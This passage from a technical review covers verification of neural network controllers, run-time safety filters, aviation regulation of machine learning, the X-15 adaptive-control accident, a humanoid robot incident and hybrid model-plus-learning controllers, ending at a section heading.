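The table lists some of the largest results with neural controllers. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used the same verification program on continuous-time plants. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) allowed for small disturbances. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) proved a different property, explained below. Volumes in the table are in the mixed units of the state variables.

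| Study | Plant | State variables | What the proof establishes | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Arm with two joints | 4 | Return to the target from joint angles within 22.5° | 53 minutes |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | Return to near the target, from a volume of 306 | 21 hours |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Never leaving a certain region | 58 hours |
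| Shi, Li and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Return to the target, from a volume of 54 | 49 seconds |
| Wei and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Return to near the target in a very light wind | 8 minutes |
| Shi, Li and colleagues | The planar drone with incomplete measurements | 8 | Return to the target, from a volume of 0.0000011 | 0.8 hours |
| Wei and colleagues | Factory arm with four joints | 8 | Return to near the target under a very small load | 9.5 hours |
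| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions | 10 | Motions draw together while they stay in a region | 11 minutes, including training |

The times can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies proved different things. In continuous time, the program has to bound the product of the Lyapunov function's slope and the plant's velocity, and bounds on products tend to be loose. Li, Zhong and colleagues also proved much larger regions, including one for the cart and pole that was 330 times the size of the previous best.

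Volumes can also mislead, because a region in eight dimensions can be fairly wide and still fill little of the space. The region with a volume of 0.0000011 fills about a thousandth of the box that Shi, Li and colleagues searched, as would a smaller box 43% as wide in every direction. However, the search box was itself small, and four of its eight dimensions allowed for errors in the state estimate.

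The proofs by Wei and colleagues cover only tiny disturbances. The proof for the factory arm, whose links weigh 4 kilograms in total, covers a vertical force of up to 0.025 newtons, about the weight of 2.5 grams. The proof for the 2-kilogram drone covers a sideways acceleration of up to 0.003 metres per second squared, which a draught from an open door could exceed. Even disturbances this small make the proof harder, because the Lyapunov function must decrease under every one of them.

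The ten-variable result covers a large region, with positions up to 10 metres from the target along each axis, speeds up to 5 metres per second and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. Harapanahalli and colleagues proved *contraction*, meaning that any two motions of the drone approach each other at a guaranteed rate. If one of them is the planned flight, the real flight converges to it. This holds only while the drone stays inside the region, and the proof does not guarantee that it will. In simulation, some flights left the region and came back. The proof also places no limit on the commands.

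Li, Zhong and colleagues could not complete a proof for a drone moving freely in three dimensions, which has twelve state variables. They simulated more than a million flights from their estimated region of attraction, and every one reached the target. Yet a longer search still often found states where the Lyapunov function failed to fall. These states make the certificate false despite the successful flights, but they do not show that the drone would crash, because a different Lyapunov function might work there.

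A small proved region can also reflect a poor certificate rather than a poor controller. For a cart and pole, Wei and colleagues proved stability for 5.4% of the state space with their neural controller and 0.19% with LQR. They then started both controllers from 200 points on the edge of the network's proved region. Both settled, the network in an average of 3.3 seconds and LQR in 5.6. The 28-fold difference in proved region therefore greatly overstates the network's advantage.

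None of this work provides a proof for an ordinary walking or racing policy. Most of these controllers were trained together with their certificates, and Wei and colleagues started theirs from LQR solutions because training from random weights often failed on larger plants. The number of state variables is a bigger obstacle than network size. The controller on the two-jointed arm has four layers of 64 units, one layer more than the policy that won the 2025 drone race in Abu Dhabi. But halving the range of each of a humanoid's 58 joint angles and velocities just once gives 2.9 × 10¹⁷ pieces, about a hundred million times the 2.7 billion that Shi, Li and colleagues needed for their hardest proof.

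Some plants avoid this growth because they are *monotone*, meaning that a higher starting state never leads to a lower one later. The program then needs to check only part of the boundary. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this property to certify safety in high dimensions. A legged robot is not monotone, since leaning further forward can make it swing further back.

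### The model inside the proof

All of these proofs assume that the plant's equations are correct. A benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the physical equations with a small network trained to approximate a drone's motion, so the verification programs don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof on this benchmark applies to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate throughout the region.

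A proof can cover a range of plants, but it then holds over a smaller region. If the plant's coefficient is a, the flat law loses control beyond x = 1.2/(a − 1). A proof for a = 1.5 therefore reaches x = 2.4, but a proof for every a from 1.4 to 1.6 reaches only x = 2. The program only has to check the two ends of that range, because the next state depends linearly on a. Wei and colleagues describe the same shortcut for larger plants, and suggest splitting the range of the uncertain quantity when the shortcut doesn't apply.

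For u = 1.2x, the algebra gave the whole interval of safe coefficients, 0.2 to 2.2, without the engineer having to guess a range first. A verification program checks only the range the engineer specifies. If it confirms that coefficients from 1.4 to 1.6 are safe, the engineer still does not know whether 1.7 is safe.

The equations may also leave out the sensors. A proof that assumed perfect measurements would not have covered the attack that gave the ANYmal robot false orientation readings.

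### Three kinds of guard

A run-time guard only has to show that the network's next command is acceptable, not that the network is right everywhere. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual parts of such a guard, or *safety filter*: a monitor that measures how close the plant is to danger, a fallback policy, and a rule, usually all-or-nothing, for when to intervene.

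The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers understand. A switch gives control to the simple controller when the other is about to drive the plant into an unsafe state. For the one-variable plant, the guard can use x_next = 1.5x − u to predict the result of each command and reject any that would increase the deviation. At x = 3 the flat law gives u = 1.2, which would lead to 3.3, so the guard rejects it and uses u = 1.2x = 3.6, which brings the plant to 0.9. The learned law can then take over again.

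A *control barrier function* measures the remaining distance to a limit. Suppose the deviation must never exceed 4. For positive x, the barrier function is h = 4 − x, and the guard might require that each step use up no more than half of the remaining distance:

h_next ≥ 0.5h

At x = 3, h is 1, so the next state can be at most 3.5. The learned command leads to 3.3, so the guard allows it. From 3.3, the learned law would take the state to 3.75, but the limit is now 3.65. The guard makes the smallest change that meets this limit, raising the command from 1.2 to 1.3.

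A *predictive safety filter* applies the idea behind MPC's stability proof by allowing a command only if the plant could still recover afterwards. Suppose the motor can deliver at most 2 units, and recovery means returning to between −1 and 1 within five further steps. The command at x = 3 would move the plant to 3.3, from which it can recover, so the filter allows it. The next command would move the plant to 3.75, from which recovery would take seven steps, so the filter rejects it and applies the first step of the recovery plan, u = 2.

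The table shows the first four steps under each guard, starting from x = 3.

| Guard | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.75 | 4.43 | 5.44 | – |
| Simplex | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 of 4 |
| Control barrier function | 3.3 | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3 of 4 |
| Predictive safety filter | 3.3 | 2.95 | 3.23 | 2.84 | 2 of 4 |

All three guards keep the deviation below 4, but only the Simplex guard brings the plant back to the target. The barrier function lets x move slowly towards 4 and then has to correct every command. Under the predictive filter, the plant oscillates indefinitely between about 2.8 and 3.6, because the filter returns control to the learned law before the recovery is complete. An engineer could fix this by letting the recovery plan finish. Reporting only that the guarded controller never broke its limit would not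 distinguish the three guards.

### When the guard's model is wrong

Suppose the true coefficient is 2.3. At x = 3 the Simplex guard still predicts 0.9 for its backup command, but the plant moves to 2.3 × 3 − 3.6 = 3.3. The backup multiplies the deviation by 1.1 at every step, because 2.3 is just outside the backup's robustness margin. The barrier guard does even worse. It allows the learned command because it predicts 3.3, but the plant jumps to 5.7, past the limit the guard was meant to enforce.

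The guard can at least detect the problem, because it predicted 0.9 and measured 3.3. But a real machine may be beyond recovery by the time the guard has enough readings to tell a wrong coefficient from a gust of wind or a faulty sensor.

Another remedy is to design the guard for the worst case. A guard that allows for any coefficient up to 1.7 must reject the learned command from x = 1.71 onwards. With a true coefficient of 1.5, the learned law would have recovered from anywhere below 2.4, so every override between 1.71 and 2.4 is unnecessary. The guard trades some performance for robustness, as an H-infinity controller does.

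*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes the same effect in small drones that must keep apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Its guard changes the policy's inputs instead of its commands, giving the policy the worst plausible positions of the other drones. The policy then slows down earlier and more often, even when there is no danger, which can lengthen flights.

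### Guards that are themselves learned

A barrier function for the one-variable plant is easy to write down. Writing one for a machine with many joints is much harder, because the function must account for what the motors can still prevent, and researchers increasingly train neural networks to produce it. *VertexCBF* (2026) learned barrier functions for plants with up to 13 state variables and 6 commands, but it gives no firm limit on their errors and relies on large numbers of simulated runs to check the functions. A learned guard may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the policy it protects.

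Once a barrier function is available, checking commands against it can scale to much larger systems than proving stability can. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, trained controllers with a built-in barrier-function guard for groups of machines with up to 1,200 state variables in total. Earlier methods of this type had rarely handled more than 16. The guard solves a small optimisation problem for the current state only, which avoids dividing a 1,200-dimensional space into pieces. Its guarantee still depends on the barrier function and the equations being correct.

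Simple guards usually run fast enough. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) measured an average of 2 milliseconds per step for a cruise-control policy and its guard together, on an ordinary processor. The guard's fallback is emergency braking, but according to the paper, the recorded braking example does not show that this fallback preserves safety. Braking hard may avoid the car in front and still cause a collision from behind.

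How much a guard reduces performance depends heavily on training. If engineers add the guard after training, the policy keeps outputting commands that the guard replaces, and nobody has optimised the resulting behaviour. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with the guard in place can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits from the start. The theorem covers the best performance that training could reach, but gives little information about how long training takes or how good a real guard is.

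*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that policies trained with their guards on for a competitive robot game learned tactics that avoided unnecessary overrides. The guard looks for the nearest command that its learned safety measure accepts, and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. A drawback of training this way is that the policy may come to rely on the guard to stop its dangerous commands, so an engineer who later removes or replaces the guard would have to test the policy again.

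In a hardware experiment, *FAITH* (2026) tested a policy trained with PPO through a fixed, learned guard. The policy had a safety rate of 100% and an average return of 18.46. In a separate comparison, a policy with no guard had a safety rate of 21.5%. Leaving the guard's effect out of training lowered the return, because PPO did not adapt to the guard, and also reduced safety slightly. *FAITH* suggests that the unadapted policy may have proposed more unsafe commands, which filled the training data and made a good guard harder to learn.

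To judge a guard, an engineer needs to know how often it changes the network's commands, as well as the safety rate and the return. If the guard changes one command in a thousand, the network is controlling the machine nearly all the time, but if it changes half of them, the machine is running largely on its backup, and the engineer might do better to improve the backup and drop the network.

### What regulators ask for

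Aviation has the most developed guidance for machine learning, but that guidance does not yet cover reinforcement learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal dates from November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative systems. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

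The proposal also limits the AI to assisting a person (Level 1) or working with a person as a team (Level 2). EASA's earlier concept paper has the same two levels. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists advanced automation as work for 2024 to 2027. A policy that sets rotor speeds 500 times a second leaves no time for a person to review its commands, so it fits poorly into either level, regardless of how it learned.

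Extending the guidance to reinforcement learning will require changes to what an assessor examines, because a reward-trained policy generates its own data as it practises. A supervised network learns from a fixed set of examples, which an assessor can check for gaps and wrong labels. For a reward-trained policy, the assessor would have to examine the simulator, the reward and the range of randomized conditions, and would still need evidence about states that the policy never visited.

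For factory machines, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A walking policy with fixed weights does not change after installation, and if a conventional emergency stop handles safety, the policy may not count as a safety component.

Aircraft developers could try a similar division, using a guard for safety and the network only for performance. An assessor could check u = 1.2x and its switching rule in an afternoon. The developer would still need to show that the coefficient stays below 2.2 in service and that the guard takes over while the motors are still strong enough to bring the plant back.

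## Accidents and experience in service

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. Its controller adjusted its own gains during the flight by following explicit rules that engineers had written, so it was neither a fixed law derived from a model nor a trained network. The accident is unusually well documented, which makes it a good test of how much an engineer can learn about the next flight from a record of safe operation.

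### A controller that tuned itself

A B-52 bomber dropped the X-15 rocket plane at about 14 kilometres. On some flights the X-15 exceeded six times the speed of sound or climbed above 100 kilometres. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect at low altitude and almost none near the top of the climb, so a control gain that suited one altitude could be badly wrong at another. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive control system built by Honeywell.

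NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's MH-96 controller worked. The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation, which passed through a simple model of how the aircraft should respond. The MH-96 subtracted the measured rate from the model's rate, multiplied the difference by a gain, and sent the result to the tail surfaces. With a high enough gain, the aircraft followed the model closely at almost any altitude. The system found that gain by raising it until the control loop began to oscillate, then lowering it whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

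The one-variable plant shows why this works. Suppose the motor produces m units of force per unit of command and the rule is u = kx, so each step multiplies x by 1.5 − mk. When mk reaches 2.5, that factor is −1, and x changes sign at every step without shrinking. A program that raises k until this oscillation appears, then lowers it slightly, keeps mk just below 2.5 without measuring m. If m halves, the program doubles k. But if m then returns to its old value and something prevents k from falling, mk jumps to almost 5, and each step makes the deviation about 3.5 times larger.

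The method did not require accurate aerodynamic data, but Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the design called for a gain margin of nearly zero at all times. It also relied on detecting an oscillation at one particular frequency. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements can contain the same frequency, and they made the system lower its gain unnecessarily. Very large commands saturated the circuits and masked the oscillation, so the gain kept rising past the point of instability.

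### The last flight

The electrical fault came from an experiment in a wingtip pod. A motor in the pod began arcing a minute after launch, on the first high-altitude flight to use it. The times in this table come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, and some altitudes come from Thompson and Welsh.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Arcing starts at about 27 km and puts noise into the aircraft's electrical system |
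| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2 min 44 s | The aircraft passes its highest point, about 80 km |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin at about 37 km and enters an inverted dive |
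| 4 min 30 s | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at their maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical noise would have mattered little in dense air, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at the lowest gain. Near the top of the climb, however, the tail surfaces had almost no effect, so the X-15 steered with small rockets. The MH-96 switched the rockets on when its average gain rose above 90% of the maximum, a sign of thin air, and off when the gain fell below 60%. The noise pushed the gain down, so the rockets stayed off for most of the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere, and Adams had no cockpit indicator showing that they were off.

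When Adams took over with the manual rocket controls, he apparently misread his attitude display, which had two modes, and turned the nose further off course. Thompson and Welsh write that the automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been working. The aircraft was flying sideways when it entered the spin. Ground control had told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

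The spin caused two further failures. A circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope disconnected the yaw damper, because its designers had assumed that any turning rate above 20 degrees per second meant a faulty sensor. The large commands and rapid rotation also masked the oscillation that would have lowered the gains, so all the gains rose to the maximum.

Adams recovered from the spin with the help of the aircraft's natural stability, but the X-15 was now diving into denser air with its pitch gain far too high. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, so each cycle took about one and a half seconds. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so this oscillation left Adams without effective control of either. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) concludes that the accelerations incapacitated him and that he died during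 the break-up or when he hit the ground.

### Two accounts of the adaptive system's role

Forty years later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They wrote that recorded flight data were unavailable, so they took the order of events from the radio conversation between Adams and the ground. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. An automatic controller replaced the pilot.

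The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, paused at about 15 degrees, and left its planned path near the top of the climb. It then began to roll rapidly, and the adaptive gains oscillated. Dydek and colleagues conclude that the system could not recover because the fault had changed the aircraft so much that the MH-96's gains, though adjustable, were inadequate. On this account, the adaptive controller failed to cope throughout the accident.

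In NASA's later analysis, Barshi and colleagues treat the electrical disturbance as the event that started the accident. They blame management for not requiring tests of the experiment's equipment before installation, and the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to warn Adams. They list the MH-96 as a contributing factor because it had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and because a fault in it could interfere with the pilot's control. But they attribute the aircraft's destruction directly to the oscillation that the MH-96 produced. They think Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to do. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission early.

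The NASA account has better evidence. Thompson and Welsh had already published flight recordings of the gains and a tail surface's movements, which show the gains falling while the noise lasted. The analysis by Orr and colleagues also used reconstructed flight data. In Dydek's simulation, the fault was a weakened tail surface and the aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas the real X-15 recovered and then began the oscillation that destroyed it. The simulated wing-rocking manoeuvre also stayed within its planned limits, unlike the real one. The simulation shows that a serious actuator fault could defeat the MH-96, but not that one occurred.

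Dydek and colleagues then designed a replacement with a stability proof, and it completed the simulated flight despite the same fault. They concluded that with a modern controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely, but one simulated fault cannot support so broad a claim. The proof allows for weakened actuators and for a limit on how far they can move. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) likewise describes a design that accommodates "actuator magnitude saturation". In the real dive, however, the tail surfaces had reached a limit on how fast they could move.

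Thompson and Welsh reached a more balanced verdict within a few years of the accident. They considered the adaptive system partly to blame for the loss. Separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster actuators, would have prevented that particular oscillation, but the system was supposed to work despite such practical limitations.

### What the earlier flights had shown

The accident happened on the MH-96's 65th flight in the X-15. Its record had looked very good until then. NASA reports that only two persistent faults affected its performance during the whole programme, and the pilot noticed just one of them. Pilots preferred the aircraft with this adaptive system for flights out of the atmosphere, and one wrote that it left him time for "sightseeing". In simulator tests, the MH-96 kept the X-15 controllable even after engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that no pilot could have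 flown it unaided.

Those successful flights covered little operating time. A typical flight lasted about 12 minutes after release from the bomber, so 65 flights amount to about 13 hours. That is far too few to test the prediction of 200 hours between failures, and for most of that time the aircraft did not face a spin, maximum gain and rapidly thickening air together.

There had also been warning signs on two of the earlier flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available movement of the tail. In the case NASA describes in detail, a modest pitch command combined with some roll was enough to cause this, because the pitch gain was at its maximum and far above the stable value. Engineers had seen related trouble on the ground simulator and had modified the system to reduce it. So they knew about the instability that later destroyed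 the aircraft and had the recordings to explain it. Pilots' ratings showed little sign of it because pilots usually could not notice the wrong gain in ordinary flight.

The evidence against the MH-96 adaptive system comes almost entirely from recordings of what it did. The two aircraft with selectable gains had no such accident, but that adds almost nothing to the evidence. The programme made 199 flights, 134 of them without the MH-96. If every flight had carried the same risk, a single fatal accident would have had a one-in-three chance of happening to the aircraft with the MH-96. That aircraft also had a different cockpit display, which contributed to the loss of control.

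*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This alone does not establish a low accident rate, which also depends on how many hours such vehicles have flown. Interest in adaptive flight control continued after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that an adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System, the agency's heavy rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15's design.

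### The thrashing humanoid

A far less serious incident in July 2025 involved a learned policy, and much less is known about it. A video showed a Unitree H1 belonging to REK, an American company that stages robot fights, hanging from a small crane. The humanoid robot, 1.8 metres tall and weighing 47 kilograms, suddenly swung its arms and legs violently until the crane fell over, narrowly missing the people beside it.

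*'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reports that nobody had independently verified the clip of the robot thrashing. Cix Liv of REK, who posted it, asked viewers to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs, and Futurism said it was unclear whether the clip was part of a publicity stunt. Liv later blamed human error, saying his team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". The report includes no statement from Unitree, so this explanation comes only from the operator.

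A humanoid's balance policy could plausibly fail in a harness because it was trained on the floor. When the robot stands, pushing a foot against the floor tips its body, and the policy learns to balance that way. In a harness, the same command swings a leg through the air, and the body hardly responds or swings in an unfamiliar direction. The next sensor reading still shows an error, so the policy may command a larger movement, which makes the body swing more.

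But Liv did not say what conditions the policy was trained in. To establish the cause, an investigator would need the recorded sensor readings and commands, and would have to reproduce the movement with the same policy in a simulator with the robot's feet off the ground. A sensor fault or a software loading error could look the same on video.

Even if Liv is right, the incident does not show that a model-driven controller would have done better. A balance controller whose equations assume that the feet are on the floor would also compute the wrong commands for a hanging robot, although its designer would have written that assumption down. With either kind of controller, a simple check could prevent the balancing program from starting until sensors in the feet detected the robot's weight.

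This incident is easy to confuse with one shown in a video that circulated in early May 2025, in which another H1 thrashed on a test frame in a Chinese factory. According to Heise's *Malfunction*, engineers switched that robot off before it injured anyone. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports a suggestion that a tether at the robot's head had upset its sense of balance, but adds that Unitree had not confirmed any explanation. Fox News later placed the July incident in a Chinese factory too, although Popular Science identifies REK as a US company.

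Incident databases can omit such uncertainties. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. Its entry for the May incident, OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), states that the robot "unexpectedly attacked an engineer" and attributes this to a fault in the robot's "auto-correction system". The July entry, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), calls that incident a malfunction, whereas the operator called it his team's mistake. Because the causes given in these summaries are guesses, researchers cannot rely on them to count the causes of incidents.

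### Learned controllers in regular operation

To judge how often a learned controller fails, an engineer needs the hours it has run, the number of failures and their causes. Published records rarely include all three, even for the well-studied machines in earlier sections.

The walking policy that helped win DARPA's underground contest rarely failed in the field. But its failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many hours it walked and how often it fell, so nobody can tell how much the weakness an adversary later found matters in practice.

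The Delft drone team reported that its most reliable racing policy succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, which totaled roughly a quarter of an hour in the air. With so few flights, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%, at 95% confidence. The team believes that most of the five failures came from hardware or development problems. If so, the policy caused at most two, and its observed failure rate falls from 12% to 5% or less. The rate therefore depends on how the team, which also built the drone, attributes the failures.

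The learning controller for the house in Indiana ran for longer. Its results cover 552 hours of operation and exclude a week lost to faults. Excluding that week makes sense when measuring energy savings, but a homeowner would count it. With that week included, the complete system worked only about three-quarters of the time, although few of the interruptions were related to what the controller had learned. The house's ordinary thermostat still operated the heat pump, so a lost command should have left an old setting in place rather than the house without heat.

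Showing that dangerous failures are rare would require much longer records. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, a controller must run for about 3,000 hours, or four months of continuous operation, without a failure. The conditions during those hours must also resemble the conditions of later use. The X-15's earlier flights did not include an arcing motor at high altitude, and a robot that has walked safely on a factory floor for a year may never have hung from a crane.

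Research teams usually describe the controller that won the race or finished the trial, and seldom the versions they abandoned, so published accounts understate how often controllers fail. Popular videos overstate it, because a robot thrashing in a harness attracts more viewers than one that stands still. Manufacturers could correct both biases by publishing fleet operating hours along with every fall, emergency stop and switch to a backup controller.

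To be useful as evidence, service records have to include the software version. Retraining can change a policy's behaviour in any conditions, including those the old version handled well, so hours logged with the old weights are weak evidence about the new ones. Hours logged before an engineer changes one gain in a model-based controller aren't automatically valid evidence for the changed controller either, but the engineer can recalculate the stability margins and determine which earlier tests to repeat.

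## Experiments that combine a physical model with learning

A *hybrid controller* combines a part computed from a physical model with a part learned from data. A run-time guard combines them only when a command looks dangerous, but in other designs both parts help choose every command. Engineers can add a learned correction to the model's command, learn the costs or equations used inside a predictive controller, or have the controller compare its own plan with a learned one.

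### A correction with a limit

In *residual learning*, an existing controller computes a command and a network adds a correction to it. The training algorithm treats the plant and its controller as a single machine, so training starts with a working system. The model racing car that learned to adjust a conventional controller's commands used this design.

In the one-variable plant, the command becomes u = 1.2x + v, where v is the network's correction. If the network's last layer keeps v between −V and V, the loop follows x_next = 0.3x − v. The deviation then eventually stays within V/0.7 whatever the network does, so an engineer can calculate this bound without inspecting the weights.

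V also limits how much the network can help. Suppose the real plant has a steady push of 0.35 per step that the model leaves out. Without a correction, x settles at 0.5. If V is 0.35, the network can at best cancel the push completely and at worst double x to 1. If V is 0.1, it can at best reduce x to 0.36 and at worst raise it to 0.64.

Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for controllers that act continuously. They use a Lyapunov function that falls whenever the size of the state exceeds

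ρ = 2(c₁W + c₂V + c₃D)/λ

Here W is the largest reference signal or outside disturbance, V is the limit on the correction, and D is the largest model mismatch. The other numbers come from the nominal model and its controller. The state ends up in a region whose size is proportional to ρ, and the network affects that size only through V. The theorem guarantees that the state stays bounded, but not that it reaches the target or that the correction helps.

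Yonezawa and colleagues conclude that the learned policy cannot destabilise the loop, but this depends on D, a bound on the mismatch that they justify only within the machine's operating region. An error in a coefficient causes a mismatch that grows with the state. If the true coefficient of the one-variable plant is 2.3, the mismatch is 0.8x. An engineer who assumes that x never exceeds 1 would set D to 0.8, and the calculation would then allow deviations of at least 1.14, outside the region where that D was valid. The real loop is unstable because 2.3 is beyond the controller's robustness margin. So the engineer has to check that the region the calculation allows fits inside the one used to choose D. The researchers do not give a numerical size for either region for their machine.

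### A vibrating powertrain

That machine was a test bench that imitates a car's powertrain, where flexible shafts and gears carry torque to the wheels. Sudden changes in torque make a powertrain vibrate, and the gap between gear teeth (*backlash*) adds a knock when the teeth meet. The model-based part was an H₂ controller, a close relative of LQG, designed for a powertrain without backlash. The network learned its corrections in simulation, with masses, damping and backlash varied by 50% either way.

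Yonezawa and colleagues compared the hybrid with the H₂ controller alone and with a policy that produced the whole command. They trained each learned version five times, then ran all five networks on the bench without further tuning. The table gives the average tracking error. The bench tests used different reference signals from the simulations, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | H₂ controller | Learned policy | Hybrid |
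|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, exact model | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Simulation, 100 random powertrains | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Simulation, every combination of extreme values | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.09 |
| Bench, 5 mm gap | 0.263 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Bench, 7.5 mm gap | 0.369 | 0.546 | 0.361 |

The correction increased the H₂ controller's error by 35% when the model was exact and reduced it by 35% at the extremes. The loss with an exact model is much like the performance that H-infinity control gives up for caution. The hybrid was also more consistent than the H₂ controller across the random powertrains, with a standard deviation of 0.31 against 0.50.

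On the bench, the hybrid outperformed the H₂ controller by 11% with the smaller gap but only 2% with the larger one, although both gaps were within the training range. The researchers suspect that the bench also had motor friction and nonlinear springs, which the simulator lacked, and they name such effects as a weakness of the hybrid. The hybrid overshot more on the bench than in simulation.

The learned policy was a weak baseline for the hybrid because it trained for only about 330,000 steps, roughly one six-hundredth as many as Kunapuli's drone policies. The researchers wanted a small network and a short training run, and they acknowledge that the policy had not learned enough. They also did not compare the hybrid with a robust model-driven design, such as an H-infinity controller.

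The researchers could plot the network's correction because it is a separate signal, and this benefit does not depend on the baselines. Just after a sudden change in torque, when the gap opened, the correction opposed the H₂ command and slowed the motor, which softened the next collision. When a network produces the whole command, an engineer usually can't see its contribution this clearly.

### Residual MPC

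*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to the MIT Humanoid, a 25-kilogram robot. MPC plans the movement 100 times a second, and a network adds a correction to the leg torques. Training simulated up to 2,048 robots at once, each with its own MPC, on a single graphics processor.

The hybrid controller could follow a wider range of speed commands than MPC alone. The range was 78% wider for walking forwards and backwards, 12% wider for walking sideways and 9% wider for turning. Under MPC alone, the robot's knees collided in fast turns because the optimisation had no constraint against it. The hybrid's reward penalised collisions, and its network learned to raise the body and swing the legs differently.

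A policy trained without MPC reached a similar range of speeds, but by tapping its feet rapidly and gliding across the floor, which probably exploited errors in the simulated contact. The hybrid took recognisable steps and used less torque. This comparison is weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning can perform at its best, because Jeon and colleagues deliberately kept the reward simple to find out how much guidance MPC could provide instead. They left out the foot-movement terms that designers often add. A thousand training updates took three to four hours with MPC and about half an hour without it.

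The researchers trained the hybrid only on flat ground with one walking rhythm. In simulation it then crossed rough and stepped terrain and followed new rhythms, including one in which both feet leave the ground at once, while MPC alone fell. When the hybrid's feet caught on steps, the researchers doubled the foot height in MPC's settings from 7.5 to 15 centimetres, and the hybrid then crossed the steps without retraining. They did not report how the policy trained without MPC performed in these conditions, so the tests don't show that the hybrid generalises better than a purely learned controller.

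Jeon and colleagues do not prove stability. They multiply the network's corrective torques by 0.1, which shrinks the correction but does not cap it. The limits inside MPC do not apply to the final command either, because the correction is added after the optimisation. Just before a foot lands, the correction almost directly opposes MPC's torques, so MPC's plan does not fully predict what the leg will do. On the real robot, the researchers tested walking forwards, sideways and turning, but avoided anything that might break it. The results for the wider speed range and unfamiliar terrain come only from simulation.

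### Correcting the model inside MPC

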